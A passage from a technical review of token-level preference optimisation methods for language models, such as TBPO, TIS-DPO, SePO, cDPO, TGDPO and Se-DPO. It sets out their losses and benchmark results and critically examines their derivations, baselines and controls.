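The correction $w_t$ depends only on the two prefixes. In TBPO-Q, it is the ratio of their normalisers, which a small added network learns to predict. In TBPO-A, it comes from the difference between their forward divergences, which the software estimates from the two models' probabilities.

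The model's odds that the loser's token is better are $e^{-m_t}$, and training tries to match them to the odds in the data. This is *ratio matching*. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch, and different choices of its generating function give different losses, including DPO's logistic one. At the paper's default settings, the loss works out to

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac14\big(e^{-m_t}-m_t-1\big)$$

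where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The rest of the longer response doesn't enter the loss at all. DPO needs only the total to favour the winner, so a gain at one token can make up for a loss at another, while this loss asks for a margin at every position. It also keeps pushing on pairs the model already gets right. Its push on a margin is ½ when the margin is zero and never falls below ¼, whereas DPO's fades to nothing.

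### Does it recover token preferences?

*TokenRatio* claims that comparisons of whole responses are enough to find a model that is optimal at the token level. According to its theorem, with enough capacity, the model that minimises the mismatch is the best one for the objective of Zeng and colleagues.

This doesn't contradict the identifiability results, because shaping leaves the best next-token probabilities unchanged. But the proof assumes that the data cover every possible pair of responses. Ordinary DPO also recovers its own token-level optimum under that assumption, so the theorem doesn't show how to get more information from the labels than DPO does.

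The paper also goes wrong when it multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability that one response beats the other, because the products for the two outcomes don't add up to 1. If the winner's token is better with probability 0.75 at each of two positions, the product is 0.56 for the winner and 0.06 for the loser, and the remaining 38% belongs to neither outcome. Rescaling the two products to add up to 1 gives the winner 0.9, which is what the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives for the summed scores. Whole-response labels therefore still constrain only the sum of the token scores.

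In practice, the loss uses the label of the whole response at every position. The paper says that these labels induce comparisons between growing prefixes, and are not merely copied to every token as hard annotations. That claim is partly right when there is plenty of data, because the label of a finished response is a noisy signal of how promising its beginning was. In the two-token example, if the reference model writes all the responses, those that start with *a* beat those that start with *b* 62.5% of the time, close to the 63.4% that the reference model's Q-function predicts.

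The two variants need different labels at the second position. People pick "aa" over "ba" 75% of the time, which matches the Q-function gap of 1.099. The advantage gap is only 0.549, which corresponds to 63%, because the first a has already received half the credit. TBPO-A still trains on the 75% label, so it counts that credit twice. The paper attributes its two variants' similar results to their corrections estimating the same quantity, but in this example the right correction is 0.693 for TBPO-Q and 0.144 for TBPO-A.

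The old ambiguity returns when data are limited. Suppose the only comparison is "aa" against "bb", "aa" wins 75% of the time, and there is no correction. A model that gives "a" a probability of 0.75 in every state fits perfectly. It scores both tokens of "bb" at −0.693, although the second "b" did no harm. Its summed scores also imply that "aa" beats "bb" 90% of the time. With TBPO-Q's correction turned on, the added network can absorb any share of the gap at the second position, and the labels don't determine how much.

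The alternative is to collect more labels. In 2D-DPO, Li and colleagues weight the loss with supplied scores for each segment of a response and for several aspects of quality. They report better results than existing methods on three benchmarks. Using only the segment scores worked less well than using both, but still better than the other methods.

### The losses side by side

*TokenRatio* also gives a later comparison of DPO, Token-level DPO and TBPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy on one of them, GSM8K, and training time on the same hardware.

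| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 18.5 | 63.8 | 68.7 | – |
| DPO | 59.3 | 34.9 | 66.2 | 74.2 | 1h52m |
| Token-level DPO | 58.4 | 28.7 | 67.9 | 75.1 | 2h29m |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 39.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 2h52m |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 39.0 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 2h38m |

Token-level DPO was better than DPO on Llama and worse on Mistral, where it lost 6 points on GSM8K. The paper groups it with DPO among the methods whose output has lower entropy, so its gain in variety didn't clearly reappear. These runs come from a competitor, but they give little reason to prefer Token-level DPO to plain DPO.

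TBPO had the best averages on both models. Judging by the standard errors for the individual tests, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point, not counting variation between training runs. With the correction switched off, TBPO still averaged 68.4 on Llama, so about half of its lead over DPO came from giving every position its own term in the loss. The other half came from the correction, whose two versions are hard to reconcile in theory.

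Swapping the winner and the loser in 10% of the training pairs lowered TBPO's average on Llama by about 3 points, to 67.5 for TBPO-Q and 67.6 for TBPO-A. Both scores are still above DPO's with clean labels, but DPO was not trained on the swapped data, so the test doesn't show which method handles wrong labels better.

The dialogue results are weaker than they look. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's data, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A's answer beat the dataset's preferred one 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Token-level DPO and 87.5% for DPO. But the fine-tuned model, which had no preference training, already won 86.5%, and with Llama 3 70B as the judge it had a higher win rate than DPO, at 91.5% against 86.2%. The test is therefore weak evidence about small differences between preference losses.

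## Weighting tokens with scores from other models

Unequal token weights leave state values in the loss and make it approximate, but many developers use them anyway because they want training to concentrate on the tokens that matter. Most of their methods have the same form. Let $\ell_t$ be the log ratio of token $t$, with β included, and let $c_t$ be a weight that the developer computes before training with the help of other models. The loss is

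$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c^w_t\,\ell^w_t-\sum_t c^l_t\,\ell^l_t\Big)$$

DPO gives every token in a response the same weight. Here, that weight is multiplied by $c_t$ for token $t$, so $c_t = 0$ drops the token.

Such a loss can beat DPO for reasons unrelated to which tokens deserve credit. If every weight were 2, it would be DPO with a doubled β. If the weights are larger in preferred responses than in rejected ones, training pushes the likelihood of preferred responses up harder than it pushes that of rejected ones down, which may keep the likelihood of preferred responses from falling. The cleanest control is to shuffle the weights among the tokens of each response, which keeps their total but removes the information about which token matters.

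### Importance sampling in TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, start from the idea that DPO would work best if all the tokens in a preferred response had the same expected reward, and likewise in a rejected one. Real responses are uneven, and the paper offers a bound to argue that unevenness makes labels unreliable. Suppose both responses have $n$ tokens, one token's reward can vary over a range of width $c$, and the expected average reward of the preferred response is higher by Δ. The probability that the preferred response nevertheless has the lower average is then at most

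$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\,\Delta^2}{c^2}\right)$$

For 100 tokens and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 0.37 when the range is 1 and 0.78 when it is 2. The proof needs the token rewards to be independent, which they aren't in running text. A higher upper bound also doesn't mean the noise is higher, so the theorem motivates the method without showing that uneven rewards harm training.

Importance sampling estimates an average over data one lacks by reweighting the data one has. Here, the missing data is the dataset with even rewards that is closest to the real one. It gives each token its real probability divided by $w=k\,e^{\mu r}$, where $r$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. The training objective therefore divides each token's advantage by $w$. Solving for the best model turns this division into a multiplication, so $w$ multiplies the token's log ratio in the loss.

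This is odd, because a token with a high reward now counts for less in the objective and more in the loss. The two are consistent because dividing the advantage by $w$ is equivalent to multiplying the divergence penalty by $w$. As with other token weights, the results presumably come from the stronger push during training, not from the optimum. The derivation also treats $w$ as a property of the position, although $w$ is defined to depend on the token at that position.

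Nobody knows the true token rewards, so the method estimates them from a "good" model $\pi^+$ and a "bad" model $\pi^-$. The estimate for a token is $d_t=\log\pi^+(y_t)-\log\pi^-(y_t)$, with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text, and the weight is

$$w_t=k\exp\big(\mu\,\min\{U,\max\{L,d_t\}\}\big)$$

The minimum and maximum replace estimates below $L$ with $L$ and estimates above $U$ with $U$. The main experiments use $L=-0.5$, $U=1.5$ and $k=1$, with μ = 1 for preferred responses and μ = −1 for rejected ones. Weights can therefore range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

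Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways:

- by prompting a single model to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one
- by fine-tuning one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones
- by running DPO once on the original pairs and once with winners and losers swapped.

They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and Mistral models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, judged safe.

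| Weights from | LLaMA2, PKU | LLaMA2, Anthropic | Mistral, PKU | Mistral, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| Prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| DPO and swapped DPO | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

The DPO construction did best everywhere, and prompting was no better than plain DPO. Prompting helped only when the training responses came from the model itself under the same contrasting prompts, where it scored 68.3% and DPO 49.8%. (Some entries may be copying mistakes. The LLaMA2 results for prompting match those for Token-level DPO on eight of ten measures, and two scores on Anthropic's data are identical for both base models.)

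On the PKU data with LLaMA2, the gains are mostly in safety, and the score from a helpfulness reward model rose only from 7.9 to 8.0. The gains were broader with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, where the average MT-Bench score rose from 6.6 to 7.3 and GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to DPO's 69% of the time. The method needs about three times DPO's computation per epoch, but DPO trained for three epochs still reached only 79.8% on the PKU safety test.

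In an ablation with equal weights, safety was 74.9%, about the same as DPO. With random weights it fell to 21%. But the random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, and a negative weight pushes a token in the wrong direction. If the weights were drawn uniformly, about a quarter of them were negative. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how shuffled weights, which are always positive, would have performed.

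Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the words that make a response harmless. The weights of these words averaged the 88th percentile within their response with the DPO construction, the 78th with fine-tuning and the 69th with prompting, the same order as the safety results. But the weights also rose with position in long responses, both preferred and rejected. Multiplying them by a factor that decays by 0.5% per token raised safety from 96.7% to 97.9%, so part of each weight reflects the token's position.

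### Keeping only the key tokens

Selective Preference Optimization, or SePO, drops most tokens altogether. (It is a different method from *Se-DPO*.) Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign token rewards to 1,000 samples and found that the top 36% of tokens in preferred responses held 80% of the reward. SePO tries to find such tokens without GPT-4, as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on preferred responses, then train it with DPO. This is the scorer, which the paper calls an oracle.
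2. Score every token in the large dataset by the log of its probability under the scorer divided by its probability under the small fine-tuned model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one.
4. Train the large model on the kept tokens only.

Step 2 treats the log ratio as a token-level reward. This relies on the additivity assumption and the theorem discussed earlier, but neither determines which tokens deserve the reward.

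A second theorem, meant to justify training the scorer on a random part of the data, is that the resulting reward is on average no higher than the one from the full dataset. The proof assumes that the trained models' probabilities average out to those of the full-data model, which doesn't follow from random sampling. Even if the assumption held, the selection depends on how tokens rank within a response, which a bound on the average reward doesn't determine.

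The final loss also differs from the common form in that it uses the average log-probability of the kept tokens under the large model, multiplied by a constant, with no reference model. This resembles SimPO, which also divides by length, so SimPO is a better baseline than DPO for judging the effect of token selection. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for scorers with about a billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback.

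| Large model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 8.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO beats DPO by 1.4 to 6.6 points, but on LLaMA2 7B, where its lead is largest, SimPO also beats DPO by most of that margin. SePO beats SimPO by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a score near 14% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the consistent direction of the gains is stronger evidence than any single difference. SePO also has the best win rate on Arena-Hard for all five models. On the maths and coding parts of MT-Bench, it comes first in only 40% of comparisons, which Yang and colleagues attribute to gaps in the reasoning when training skips tokens.

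The most relevant experiment varied the share of kept tokens from 10% to 90%, separately for preferred and rejected responses. For LLaMA2 7B, the win rate rose from 8.4% with 10% of both to 14.8% with 50% of both, then stayed around 14.7%. Training on half the tokens therefore worked as well as training on nearly all of them, which supports the idea that many tokens add little. The results give no sign that those tokens do harm, although the paper describes training on every token as noisy. No run used randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how well a random half would have done.

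### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, define a token's importance by experiment. They cut wrong solutions to maths problems after each token and had the model complete the solution 64 times from each cut. The *critical token* is the first one after which none of the 64 completions is correct and fewer than 5% are correct from every later cut. In one example, every completion after the word "owed" was wrong, but replacing it with "paid" often led to a right answer.

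They found such a token in all 100 wrong solutions from MATH and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. This was almost bound to happen, since few continuations can recover once a wrong final answer is in the text. When they forbade the critical token and made the model write another in its place, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and in over 90% of cases at least one of 64 attempts did.

The critical token differed from the token that human annotators marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH ones. On MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A critical token is a point where the chance of a correct answer falls to about zero, so it resembles a token with a very negative advantage. Which tokens are critical depends on the model that finishes the solution, and a stronger model might still reach the correct answer after "owed".

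Resampling is expensive, at an average of about 580,000 extra tokens per GSM8K solution. The training method, cDPO, instead fine-tunes one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then combines their probabilities $P^p$ and $P^n$ for each token:

$$\log s_t=(1+b)\log P^p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-b\log P^n(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log Z$$

The constant $b$ is 1 in the experiments, and $Z$ makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to 1. (The paper calls the constant β, which has another meaning here.) A low $s_t$ marks a likely critical token. Tokens in rejected responses get a weight of $1-s_t$. Tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1, because Lin and colleagues worry that scoring correct solutions would penalise valid tokens.

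Because the score $s_t$ is a probability, the weights depend more on how likely a token is than on the contrast between the models. Where the two models agree, $s_t$ equals the probability they both give the token, so the weight is one minus that probability. An unusual word therefore gets a weight close to one, whether or not it is harmful.

The experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. The experiments included DPO runs from two starting points. RPO is DPO with an added term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses.

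| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO, two starting points | 71.3 and 70.5 | 30.5 and 29.4 |
| Token-level DPO | 71.7 | 30.8 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

cDPO beats DPO by 6 to 7 points on GSM8K and 3 to 4 on MATH500, and it beats RPO by 1.8 and 1.1 points. RPO has no token weights, so most of cDPO's advantage over DPO can be gained without finding critical tokens. The learning curves suggest that cDPO and RPO improve on DPO for the same reason, since both raised the likelihood of correct solutions during training while DPO lowered it.

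Another weakness of the comparison is that Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO, because its weights on rejected responses are below 1, but left it unchanged for the other preference methods. The preferred responses, whose weights are still 1, therefore got larger steps than in any baseline run. The main results also don't include random weights or a constant weight below 1 on the rejected responses. A constant weight would show whether penalizing those responses less is enough on its own.

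### One rejected response under three schemes

Suppose the question is again about the capital of Australia and the rejected response is "Surely it is lovely Sydney." All three schemes use the same good and bad models, so only their rules differ. The probabilities are invented. For cDPO, the tokens not shown have the same probabilities relative to one another in both models.

| Token | Good model | Bad model | Log of the ratio | TIS-DPO weight | SePO | cDPO weight |
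|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 1.65 | kept | 0.99 |
| it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.63 | dropped | 0.06 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | dropped | 0.10 |
| lovely | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | dropped | 0.99 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.79 | 1.65 | kept | 0.99 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | dropped | 0.10 |

All three schemes give "Sydney" their largest weight, but each gives the same weight to at least one harmless word. TIS-DPO does so because it clamps both −0.92 and −1.79 to −0.5. SePO keeps 30% of the six tokens, which rounds to two, and "Surely" has the second-lowest score. cDPO gives "lovely" the same weight as "Sydney" only because both models assigned it a low probability.

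DPO's weights for this response add up to 6, TIS-DPO's to 6.9 and cDPO's to 3.2. In this example, cDPO roughly halves DPO's overall push against the rejected response, separately from how it distributes weight among the tokens.

### Rewards from an earlier DPO run

*TGDPO*, from the ICML 2025 conference, takes token rewards $\hat r$ from an existing scorer and lets them decide how far each token may move from the reference model. For one token at a time, with the reward $r$ that people's preferences reflect and any positive function $f$, the best model has a closed form:

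$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta f(\hat r(s,a))}\right)$$

Solving for $r$ gives $\beta f$ times the sum of the token's log ratio and $\log Z(s)$. Adding this up over two responses gives a weighted DPO loss plus normalisers that cannot be computed. The paper drops them, arguing that the logistic function is increasing, so the same changes to the model raise the preference probability with or without them.

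That is true for a single pair, but a model has to fit many pairs with different leftover terms. Suppose people prefer one response 75% of the time, so the total gap should be 1.099, and the leftover terms contribute 1. The weighted log ratios should then supply only 0.099, but a loss that omits the leftover terms trains them to supply all 1.099.

The token rewards come from a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same kind of data. Its log ratio, with β included, is $\hat r$, and the weights are $1+\alpha\hat r$ in preferred responses and $1-\alpha\hat r$ in rejected ones. So a token that DPO had made less likely gets more weight in a rejected response and less in a preferred one. In the experiments, each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and the worst as a pair. The table shows win rates in percent, with DPO's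 first in each cell.

| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 43.9 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 45.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 35.8 | 23.2 → 25.4 | 29.4 → 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 43.0 | 26.4 → 30.7 | 43.1 → 46.9 |

The headline gains of *TGDPO*, up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench and 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2, both come from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

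These gains are hard to explain from the formula. The best run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PairRM labels used α = 0.5 and rewards from a DPO model with β = 0.01. With a log ratio of −1.79, "Sydney" would have a reward of −0.018 and a weight of 1.009. Even a token that DPO had made 22,000 times less likely would get a weight of only 1.05. With such weights, the loss is almost exactly DPO's, yet the paper reports that it falls much faster. It also reports that training to convergence cut DPO's AlpacaEval win rate to 30.7%, while its own method had a win rate of 43.9% at convergence. Either the code scales the rewards differently from the formula, or the runs differed in something besides the weights.

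The ablation on reward quality raises the same doubt. A DPO model trained with β = 0.1 scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.7% for one trained with β = 0.01. Using rewards from the worse model gave 42.8%, and using rewards from the better one gave 43.9%. On Arena-Hard, both sets of rewards gave 34.3%. *TGDPO* presents this as robustness to the quality of the rewards. The results would also look like this if the rewards hardly mattered, and a run with shuffled rewards would distinguish the two explanations.

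### Masks and matching

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas et al., 2024) puts weights on both the log ratios and the divergence terms of Token-level DPO. One version computes the weights from the reference model's internal activations. Under the formula as printed, they average to zero over a response, so some are negative, although the derivation requires weights between 0 and 1. The other version is an exception to the rule that weights stay fixed, because a small added network learns them during training and sets many to exactly zero. In a task of writing positive film reviews, the share of log-ratio weights equal to zero started at about 80% and fell to as little as 20%. The results are mixed. After training on Anthropic's dialogue data, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model averaged 6.65 on a set of reasoning and instruction tests with learned weights and 5.74 with DPO, but the fine-tuned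 model had scored 7.22 before either. In code generation, the learned weights beat DPO on one benchmark with 100 attempts per problem (64.8% against 62.4%) and lost on another (42.7% against 46.3%).

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), or OTPO, weights tokens by comparing the two responses. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, to distribute a fixed total weight over pairs of tokens, one from each response, according to how related they are in meaning. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight, and extraneous ones get less. This seems sensible if one answer says "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", but it would fail when the decisive flaw is a sentence that the better response doesn't contain. Fixing the total weight is useful because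 it limits how far the weights can change the overall scale of the loss.

### Better credit or a different balance

A change in the effective β is unlikely to explain TIS-DPO's advantage over equal weights. The constant $k$ multiplies every weight, so varying it is the same as varying β. Safety was 95.8% with $k=0.5$, 96.7% with $k=1$ and 95.2% with $k=2$. These results differ by less than 2 points, while the gap to equal weights is about 22 points.

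The balance between preferred and rejected responses is harder to rule out as an explanation. The clamp lets weights rise to 4.48 in preferred responses but only to 1.65 in rejected ones. In a run on Reddit summaries, the weighted reward of preferred responses rose during training, while their reward under DPO fell. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests when its preferred refusals lose probability, so a stronger push on preferred responses could by itself improve safety scores. The tests with equal weights and different values of $k$ don't check this, because they treat the two responses alike.

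The size of the weights hardly mattered either. Halving μ, which replaces each weight by its square root, gave 96.1%, and doubling it gave 95.9%. If the method worked by assigning credit precisely, the results would probably be more sensitive to μ. The method may need, or provide, only a rough separation of good tokens from bad ones.

SePO has the clearest evidence that the choice of tokens matters, because every scorer keeps the same number of tokens and leaves the scale unchanged. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate was about 9 points lower with a 70-million-parameter scorer than with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. TinyLLaMA ended up below its starting point when its scorer had seen less than 40% of the preference data. Choosing the wrong tokens therefore hurts performance, but in the runs that varied the share of tokens kept, choosing the right ones was no better than keeping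 nearly all of them. A good scorer thus mostly avoids a loss that the selection itself causes.

A developer who wants to know whether weights from another model give the right tokens credit could train five models, with the same search over β and the learning rate for each:

1. DPO without weights.
2. The method's own weights.
3. The same weights, shuffled within each response.
4. One constant for all preferred responses and another for all rejected ones, equal to the average weights in each group.
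5. Weights that depend only on how unlikely the reference model found each token, rescaled to the same averages.

If the second model is no better than the fourth, the gain comes from scale or balance. The third model tests whether uneven weighting alone helps. The fifth tests whether the extra models add anything to plain surprisal, a question that matters most for cDPO. None of the controls needs another scoring model, because they all reuse weights or probabilities the developer already has.

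## Weighting tokens with the model's own signals

Taking token weights from other models requires extra training, and the weights stay fixed while the model being trained changes. Several methods from 2026 need no separate scoring model because they derive the weights from the model's own log ratios, gradients, attention or probabilities. Two of the four methods below recompute the weights during training. The other two compute them once from the starting model, so they avoid the extra training, but their weights still stay fixed.

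### Which tokens have the largest scores

The case for recomputing the weights rests on a measurement in *Se-DPO*. *Se-DPO* trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples with ordinary DPO, and computed the log ratios in 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth by absolute log ratio early in training were still there at the end. In a separate run with the method's learned weights, the overlap was 33.6%. Two unrelated rankings would share 20%, so the early weights are a poor guide to which tokens will matter most later.

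Part of the change in the learned weights must come from the small network that produces them, because this network also starts untrained. The raw log ratios are better evidence that the model itself changes its ranking of tokens.

The ranking's steady movement towards its final order, which the paper takes as a sign of stabilisation, would look much the same under random drift. If each score started at zero and moved by independent random steps of equal size, its correlation with the final score would be about 0.5 after a quarter of the run and 0.87 after three quarters. At the last checkpoint the correlation is 1 by definition. The measurement therefore shows that weights taken early in training go out of date, but not that later ones are better.

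### The variance-minimising weight

The method treats each log ratio $\hat r_t$ as a noisy estimate of a true token reward $r^*_t$, with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. It looks for weights $c_t$ that make the weighted sum of the scores as steady as possible while holding the total size of the rewards fixed:

$$\min_{c\ge 0}\;\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t c_t|r^*_t|=C\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad c_t\propto\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

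Raising $c_t$ slightly adds variance in proportion to $2c_t\sigma_t^2$ and adds to the fixed total in proportion to $|r^*_t|$. At the best solution, the ratio of these two must be the same for every token, which gives the formula. Here is an invented example, with weights rescaled to average 1:

| Token | Size of the reward | Noise variance | Reward over variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 150 | 2.00 |
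| lovely | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 50 | 0.67 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the total reward is 2.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. With these weights it is 3.5 times.

The formula assumes that the noise at different tokens is independent, or nearly so. The measured correlation between the noise at neighbouring tokens was below 0.05, which supports this assumption.

The constraint is harder to justify because it uses the absolute values of the rewards, while the loss sums the signed rewards. If "lovely" had a true reward of −0.06 in a preferred response, it would still get a weight of 0.67 and would lower the response's total. If the constraint fixed the signed total instead, the best weight for "lovely" would be zero. The formula therefore makes the sum more stable but may not preserve the preference it is supposed to express.

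### Entropy, the calibration network and warm-up

The true reward and its noise are unknown, so the method substitutes $|\hat r_t|$, the absolute log ratio at the current training step, for the reward, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution for the noise. This entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

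This was checked by measuring how much each token's log ratio varied across the checkpoints in the second half of training. The variance had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86 with the entropy. A strong correlation would be expected in almost any fine-tuning run, because nearly certain tokens have log ratios close to zero. The variance also includes steady change during training as well as noise. The entropy therefore predicts how much a score moves, which only partly reflects how wrong the score is.

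Dividing by entropy would also give huge weights to nearly certain tokens with tiny rewards. The method instead trains a calibration network that takes the absolute log ratio and the entropy as inputs and returns a weight. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 65 parameters in total. The last step divides each weight by the average weight in its response, so that the weights average 1, as they do in DPO.

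The network is trained on the same preference loss as the language model, and that loss doesn't involve variance. The formula above explains the choice of inputs, but the network can learn any function of them that lowers the loss. It also can't distinguish a token that has become more likely from one that has become less likely by the same factor, because it receives only the size of the log ratio.

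Every log ratio is zero at the start of training, so the first 4% of steps use ordinary DPO. The whole method took 103.7 minutes on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 97.1 minutes for DPO.

### Results and their weak points

The table gives raw AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates in percent and MT-Bench scores out of 10, with DPO first and *Se-DPO* second in each cell.

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
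|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard gains on the 8-billion-parameter model are larger than those of most token-weighting methods. Longer answers explain only a small part of these gains. With ArmoRM labels, the model's AlpacaEval answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 47.4%, compared with 38.2% for DPO.

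The 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 on MT-Bench before any preference training, so both runs made it worse on this test, which is a serious problem. With PairRM labels, the trained model scored above 9 in writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in maths. *Se-DPO* doesn't break down DPO's scores by category, so we can't tell how much of the weakness is new. The pattern would fit a method that trains a model to write appealing answers at the expense of correct ones.

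The baseline results were also probably copied from *TGDPO*. All 24 win rates for DPO and *TGDPO*, on three benchmarks and in four settings, match its published numbers to the first decimal, and independent reruns would almost certainly differ somewhere. If the numbers were copied, the new model and its baselines may have faced different versions of the judge. The two smaller models also used LoRA, which takes less compute because it updates only small added matrices, so the comparison changes one more thing besides the token weights.

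### Whether noisy scores come from early training

Chen and colleagues found high DPO scores on line breaks but not on the tokens that decided a maths answer. *Se-DPO* suggests that such noise reflects an early stage of training rather than an inherent limit of the log ratio. If so, a developer could trust the scores of a finished DPO model far more than the critics do.

The drift measurements compare each ranking only with the final ranking, not with the tokens that matter, so they don't test the claim. A run's ranking could stabilize with line breaks near the top. Line breaks in poems could still get large learned weights, which the paper attributes to the structure they carry.

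The experiments offer two indirect tests. One is a control called Static-Credit, which freezes the weights at the end of the warm-up. With ArmoRM labels on the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO and 50.6% for the updated weights. But the warm-up ends only 4% of the way through training, when the scores should be at their worst. The other test is *TGDPO*, which also uses fixed weights but takes them from a finished DPO run. It beat Static-Credit on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four settings. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it also beat the updated weights on AlpacaEval 2, by 35.8% to 34.2%.

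The other test varies the length of the warm-up. If early scores are noisy and later ones good, a longer warm-up should help, at least until too little training remains. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Arena-Hard win rates were 22.1% without a warm-up, 28.8% with the default 4%, 22.8% with 20% and 25.2% with 50%, compared with 23.2% for DPO. There is no clear trend, and the drop between 4% and 20% suggests that the default was a lucky setting or that results vary a lot between runs.

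Other evidence is less favourable to the claim. Gao and colleagues tested fully trained DPO scorers on ProcessBench, and only the larger one found errors reasonably well, so model size seems to matter at least as much as the stage of training.

A direct test would score solutions with labelled errors at every checkpoint of a long DPO run. If the claim is right, error detection should improve throughout the run and end clearly better than plain surprisal, while punctuation's share of the top fifth should fall. It would also help to repeat the run with a different random seed, because if two finished runs on the same data rank different tokens highest, the final ranking is still largely noise.

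### Weights from gradients

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) judge which tokens matter by what else would change if training made a rejected token less likely, rather than by the log ratio. A rejected response often contains correct facts or formatting, and lowering their probability can also lower the probability of the preferred response.

The method works as follows:

1. For each preferred response, compute the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the response more likely.
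2. Average these gradients over the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, compute its own gradient, and take its dot product with the gradient of the paired preferred response and with the dataset average. Keep the larger of the two as the score $s_t$.
4. Turn the score into a weight, $w_t=\sigma\big(-s_t/\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|\big)$.

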